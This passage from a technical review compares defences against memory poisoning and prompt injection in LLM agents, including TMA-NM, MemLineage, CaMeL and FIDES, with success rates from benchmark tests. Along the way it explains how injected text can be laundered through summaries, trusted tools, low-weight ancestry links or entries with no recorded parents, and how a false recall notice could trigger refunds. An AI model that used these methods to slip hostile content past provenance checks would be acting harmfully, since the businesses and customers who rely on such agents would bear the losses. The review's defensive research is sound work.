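Louck tested the design, called TMA-NM, on eight models from six companies, including GPT-5 Chat, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The scenarios covered twelve fields, such as payroll and healthcare, and actions such as paying, changing a setting or sending data. The last column below covers legitimate actions based on an untrusted source with no confirmation. A low figure there means the system asked the user first.

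| Defence | Direct attack succeeded | Laundering succeeded | Confirmed legitimate actions allowed | Unconfirmed legitimate actions run automatically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Scoring content for trust | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Lineage | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Labels within one session | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

With no successes in 192 attempts at each form of laundering, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2%. Sampling error matters little, though, because the outcomes follow almost entirely from the rules that Louck wrote for each defence. Against an undefended agent, summaries succeeded 74% of the time, trusted tools 68% and planted agreement 61%, an average of 68%. The two defences that score 68% therefore stopped no laundering. The figure for lineage matches what would result from blocking all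 the planted agreement and nothing else, since $(74+68+0)/3\approx47$.

The rival defences were Louck's own simplified versions. The within-session labelling defence treats everything in memory as clean, so it could not have blocked a poisoned entry. The table is good evidence that these simplified rules miss some attacks, but it does not measure the published systems they represent. The 0% for TMA-NM also depends on the test program supplying correct origin labels.

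A separate test better supports the claim about content because it used real judgements by a model. A language model scored each entry from 0 to 100 for maliciousness, and Louck varied the score at which the system blocked an entry. At settings that allowed every legitimate action, at least 25.9% of laundering attacks got through. The system stopped every attack only when it blocked everything. Among settings that let through less than 5% of attacks, the best allowed only a third of legitimate actions.

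Louck also connected the design to Mem0. The labels were stored in a separate record, so Mem0 could not alter them when it merged or rewrote entries. Across six models and 96 episodes, attacks succeeded half the time without the defence and never with it. The system allowed 95 of 96 legitimate actions both with and without the defence.

Without the confirmation route, attacks still failed, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%. Nobody has measured how often a real business has two independent trusted sources for a routine decision.

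### MemLineage: signatures and ancestry

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a system that records both who wrote an entry and what it came from. Each registered user, agent or tool holds a cryptographic key. The program signs every entry with its writer's key and adds it to a log that nobody can rewrite without detection. Deleting an entry adds a marker to the log and leaves the original record in place.

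A signature proves who wrote an entry, but a laundered summary has a perfectly valid signature from the agent that wrote it. MemLineage therefore also stores links from each entry to its parents, the entries that may have influenced it. Every link has a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. Labels run from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, and a new entry $c$ takes the worst label among its strongly linked parents $P_c$:

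$$t(c)=\max_{p\in P_c}\ \mathbf{1}[\,w(p,c)>\theta\,]\;t(p).$$

The bracket equals 1 if the weight exceeds the threshold $\theta$ and 0 otherwise. An external label passes down a chain through any number of rewrites and sessions, as long as every link has a weight above $\theta$. A gate then refuses a sensitive tool call that depends on an entry with this label.

The rule's main weakness is the weight it gives each parent. In the simplest setting, every retrieved entry counts as a parent with weight 1. In a more selective setting, a language model scores how much each parent mattered, and its scores may fall as the text moves further from the original. Ouyang and Hou simulated weights that start at 0.9 and shrink by 30% at each rewrite, which gives 0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the external label survives four rewrites and disappears at the fifth. The rule labels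 an entry as trusted when no parent passes the threshold, so after enough of these rewrites, external text is labeled as trusted.

An attacker could also try to keep the harmful parent's weight below the threshold. In one test, an attack got through with a weight of 0.20 against a threshold of 0.3. Another attack succeeded because the entry had no recorded parents. A strict mode refuses sensitive actions based on entries without recorded parents, but it also blocked one of four ordinary workflows, in which a user had directly saved a reminder to send an email.

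Most of the evidence comes from a scripted test that calls no language model. In that test, signatures alone stopped one of three attacks, the one whose writer had no registered key, and MemLineage stopped all three. Ouyang and Hou also ran a version with language models, in which one session summarised an external document and a later session read the summary. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex took the harmful action in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4-mini in 2 of 10. Neither did so with MemLineage, although with so few trials the true rates could be as high as 16% and 28% respectively.

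Ouyang and Hou tested MemLineage on six banking attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark. They made the undefended agent unusually easy to deceive, and all six attacks succeeded against it, but none succeeded with MemLineage. One version of the gate replaces an attacker's value with one from a trusted source, such as the account on a verified bill. The agent completed four of the six original tasks with this version and two with a version that only refuses the action. Ouyang and Hou used the benchmark's own answers to determine which values the gate should trust, and a real organization would have to get this information from its own systems.

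Louck classes MemLineage as malleable because laundering can drop a link in an entry's recorded ancestry, after which the entry defaults to trusted. This criticism holds for the selective setting and for entries with unrecorded parents. It applies less to the simplest setting, in which a paraphrase still inherits the label of whatever the agent retrieved. Louck also tried a stricter lineage rule that refuses an action when its ancestry is unclear. The rule stopped laundering by summary, but 74% of attacks through a trusted tool still worked, and it blocked every legitimate action with unclear ancestry.

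Louck's design also needs information about what an agent had read before it wrote a note, so the two systems are more alike than their descriptions suggest. They differ mainly in whether anything, such as a judge's low score, can later remove an untrusted label.

### CaMeL and FIDES: labels within a session

Other systems label individual values while an agent works on one task. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL, the Google DeepMind defence that fixes the tool calls in advance, does this with two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program for the task. If the shop's owner asks the agent to pay today's invoice, the program might fetch the email, extract the account number and amount, and make the payment. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the two values.

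Harmful text in the email can still change those values, as it did in Ji and colleagues' smart-home test. Each value therefore carries a record of its sources and who may read it. Before the payment, an ordinary function checks these records and can refuse an account number that came from an email.

*CaMeLoT* is an extension that checks the whole program before any of it runs, so it can enforce rules about order, such as requiring staff approval before any refund. It ranks text extracted by the second model as less trustworthy than the raw untrusted text. Within the session, a summary can therefore never get a more trusted label than its source.

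*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that gives the planning model more freedom. FIDES puts untrusted results into variables and shows the planning model only the variables' names. The model can pass a variable to a tool, have a separate model extract something from it, or open it and read the text. As under Biba's low-water-mark policy, reading the text makes the model's whole context untrusted, so the agent can no longer use consequential tools on its own.

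With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo. With the policy checks off, some attacks got through, so hiding text in variables was not enough. With GPT-4o and policies enforced, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner. However, these defences complete fewer tasks than an agent without such restrictions, with losses of up to 30% cited in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026).

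Kolluri and colleagues reduce the number of human approvals by telling the agent about the policies and letting it ask a person to endorse a piece of data. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. On AgentDojo, their agent needed up to 1.9 times fewer human interventions. But endorsing an email makes all of it trusted, so a person who skims it could approve a harmful eleventh job along with the rest.

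These labels normally last only as long as the task. Ouyang and Hou point out that FIDES discards them when a run ends, so a note saved in one session has no label in the next. A builder could store the label with the note, but that raises the problem of ancestry again. The builder could instead treat everything read from memory as untrusted, including the payments agent's own records.

### Promotion from candidate to trusted memory

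Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, keep unverified notes in a separate place. They study harmful text that gets one agent to save it and pass it on to others. In tests on three unnamed open-source frameworks, such text spread from an agent limited to files and messages to one that could run code, which then carried out the attacker's instructions. They do not report how many trials this result is based on.

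In their defence, agents may write summaries, notes and outside content only to a candidate memory, which the program never loads automatically. An entry $c$ moves to trusted memory only if it passes five checks:

$$\mathrm{Promote}(c)\iff \mathrm{Schema}(c)\wedge\mathrm{Source}(c)\wedge\mathrm{Scope}(c)\wedge \mathrm{Auth}(c)\le A_{\max}\wedge \mathrm{TTL}(c)\le T_{\max}.$$

The entry must fit a fixed format, come from an allowed source and be intended for an allowed set of readers. Its authority and lifetime must stay below set limits. A model may propose an entry, but the program determines whether to accept it. Free-text instructions, commands and changes to permissions fail the format check.

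The program also lowers an agent's trust level when the agent reads untrusted content, much as the low-water-mark policy does, and labels everything the agent then writes as tainted. The agent may still summarise or classify text, but its high-risk actions need approval or fail until a reset or an outside check clears the agent.

Zha and Wang report that the full defence blocked every attack they had demonstrated while ordinary work continued. However, they tested it on only one of the three frameworks and published no success rates or measure of lost work.

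Before promoting a recall notice, the shop might require it to have a product code, manufacturer, date and expiry. An entry telling the payments agent to refund somebody would fail this check. A false recall with the right fields would pass if the shop allows web pages as a source, but if the shop disallows them, genuine recalls found on the web would fail too.

### What shared memory would need

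Louck puts memory shared between agents out of scope and suggests, as a next step, linking several authorities that assign origin labels. MemLineage can record different agents as writers, but its tests don't pass entries from a weak agent to a privileged one. The requirements below are therefore inferred from these designs, which nobody has tested in this setting.

A label would have to name the agent that wrote the entry and everything that agent had read. For example, the research agent might save a note about a recall, the support agent might use it to write a refund rule, and the payments agent might record a refund made under that rule.

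| Entry | Writer | What the writer had read | Label based on the writer alone | Label based on everything read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall note | Research agent | Web page | Agent | Untrusted |
| Refund rule | Support agent | Recall note | Agent | Untrusted |
| Record of the refund | Payments agent | Refund rule, customer's order | Agent | Untrusted |

The labels are most useful in the lower two rows. Without them, the owner could have guessed that the research agent's notes come from the web, but a rule written by the support agent looks like the shop's own policy.

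The surrounding program would have to record what each agent read, because a compromised agent could leave something out. MemClaw's provenance chains, for example, were only as complete as the links that writers supplied. The record should also cover everything the agent has read since its context was last cleared. MemLineage's automatic setting lists only the entries from the most recent retrieval as parents. If a support agent read the recall note, looked up an order and then wrote the refund rule, the rule would apparently not be linked to the note.

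All the agents would also need to use the same labels with the same meanings. If the support agent runs on another company's platform, the shop can't check how that platform assigned its labels. Ouyang and Hou treat messages from agents on hosts the owner doesn't control as external. That seems the right default for shared entries too.

The shop would also need a rule for a trusted agent that is compromised. If injected text has misled the agent's model, the surrounding program still records the web page, so the label stays correct. If an attacker has stolen the agent's key or taken over its host, the attacker can write an entry with no parents and a valid signature. Ouyang and Hou assume this doesn't happen, and their default rule would trust the entry.

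A safer rule would treat any entry with missing ancestry as untrusted and never allow a consequential action on one agent's word alone. Louck tested a similar rule against trusted sources that had been compromised. When the rule required two confirmations, no attacks succeeded with one compromised source, but 67% succeeded with two independent ones. Requiring three confirmations reduced that 67% to 0%. With two compromised sources that shared a data supplier, attacks also succeeded 67% of the time if the program counted the sources separately, but never if it counted them as one.

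Independence matters more than the number of confirmations. Suppose each of two sources has a 2% chance of being compromised (the figures here are invented). If they are independent, the chance that both are compromised is $0.02^2=0.04\%$. If they also rely on a shared data feed that has a 1% chance of being compromised, and a compromised feed compromises both, the chance rises to about $0.01+0.99\times0.0004\approx1.04\%$, which is 26 times as high.

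The owner would also want to undo the damage after finding a compromised agent. If each entry's full ancestry were recorded, the program could find every entry derived from that agent's notes and withdraw those entries' authority, though this would not reverse refunds already paid.

### False facts behind correct values

Origin labels work best when the attacker wants to change a particular value, such as an account number. If a false recall notice prompts a refund, every value in the refund may be correct and only the reason for it false.

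Whether Louck's algorithm catches this depends on what it means for an untrusted entry to "push" a value. If the entry has to state the account number to count as pushing it, then $U$ is empty and the refund goes through at step 2. If any entry that influenced the decision counts, the algorithm has to identify what influenced the model, and Louck acknowledges that tracing even one value to its source is difficult when a system's inner workings are hidden.

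This question doesn't arise in FIDES, because the payments agent can't issue the refund alone once it has read the untrusted notice. But harmless notes also block legitimate actions. In a scripted comparison by Ouyang and Hou, a rule of this kind allowed none of 13 legitimate actions that mixed trusted and untrusted context. Checking each value separately allowed nine of them and still blocked every value from the attacker. None of the 13 cases paired correct values with a false reason, a combination that separate checks would probably miss.

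Some harmful effects involve no action that a gate could check. A false note that a recall has ended might lead the payments agent to refuse a refund a customer is owed. Louck reports that untrusted entries still biased agents' answers at a high rate under every defence tested, including TMA-NM, which is designed only to control consequential actions.

A biased answer can still lead to an action if a person relies on it. Suppose the research agent reads a supplier's flattering website and takes notes that shape a report recommending the supplier. The owner reads the report and tells the payments agent to pay a deposit. That instruction arrives on the user's channel, so it gets the highest trust label, and the website no longer appears in the record of the payment. Louck's design shows the source of untrusted memories alongside an answer, but this helps the owner notice the website's influence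 only if they look at the source before deciding.
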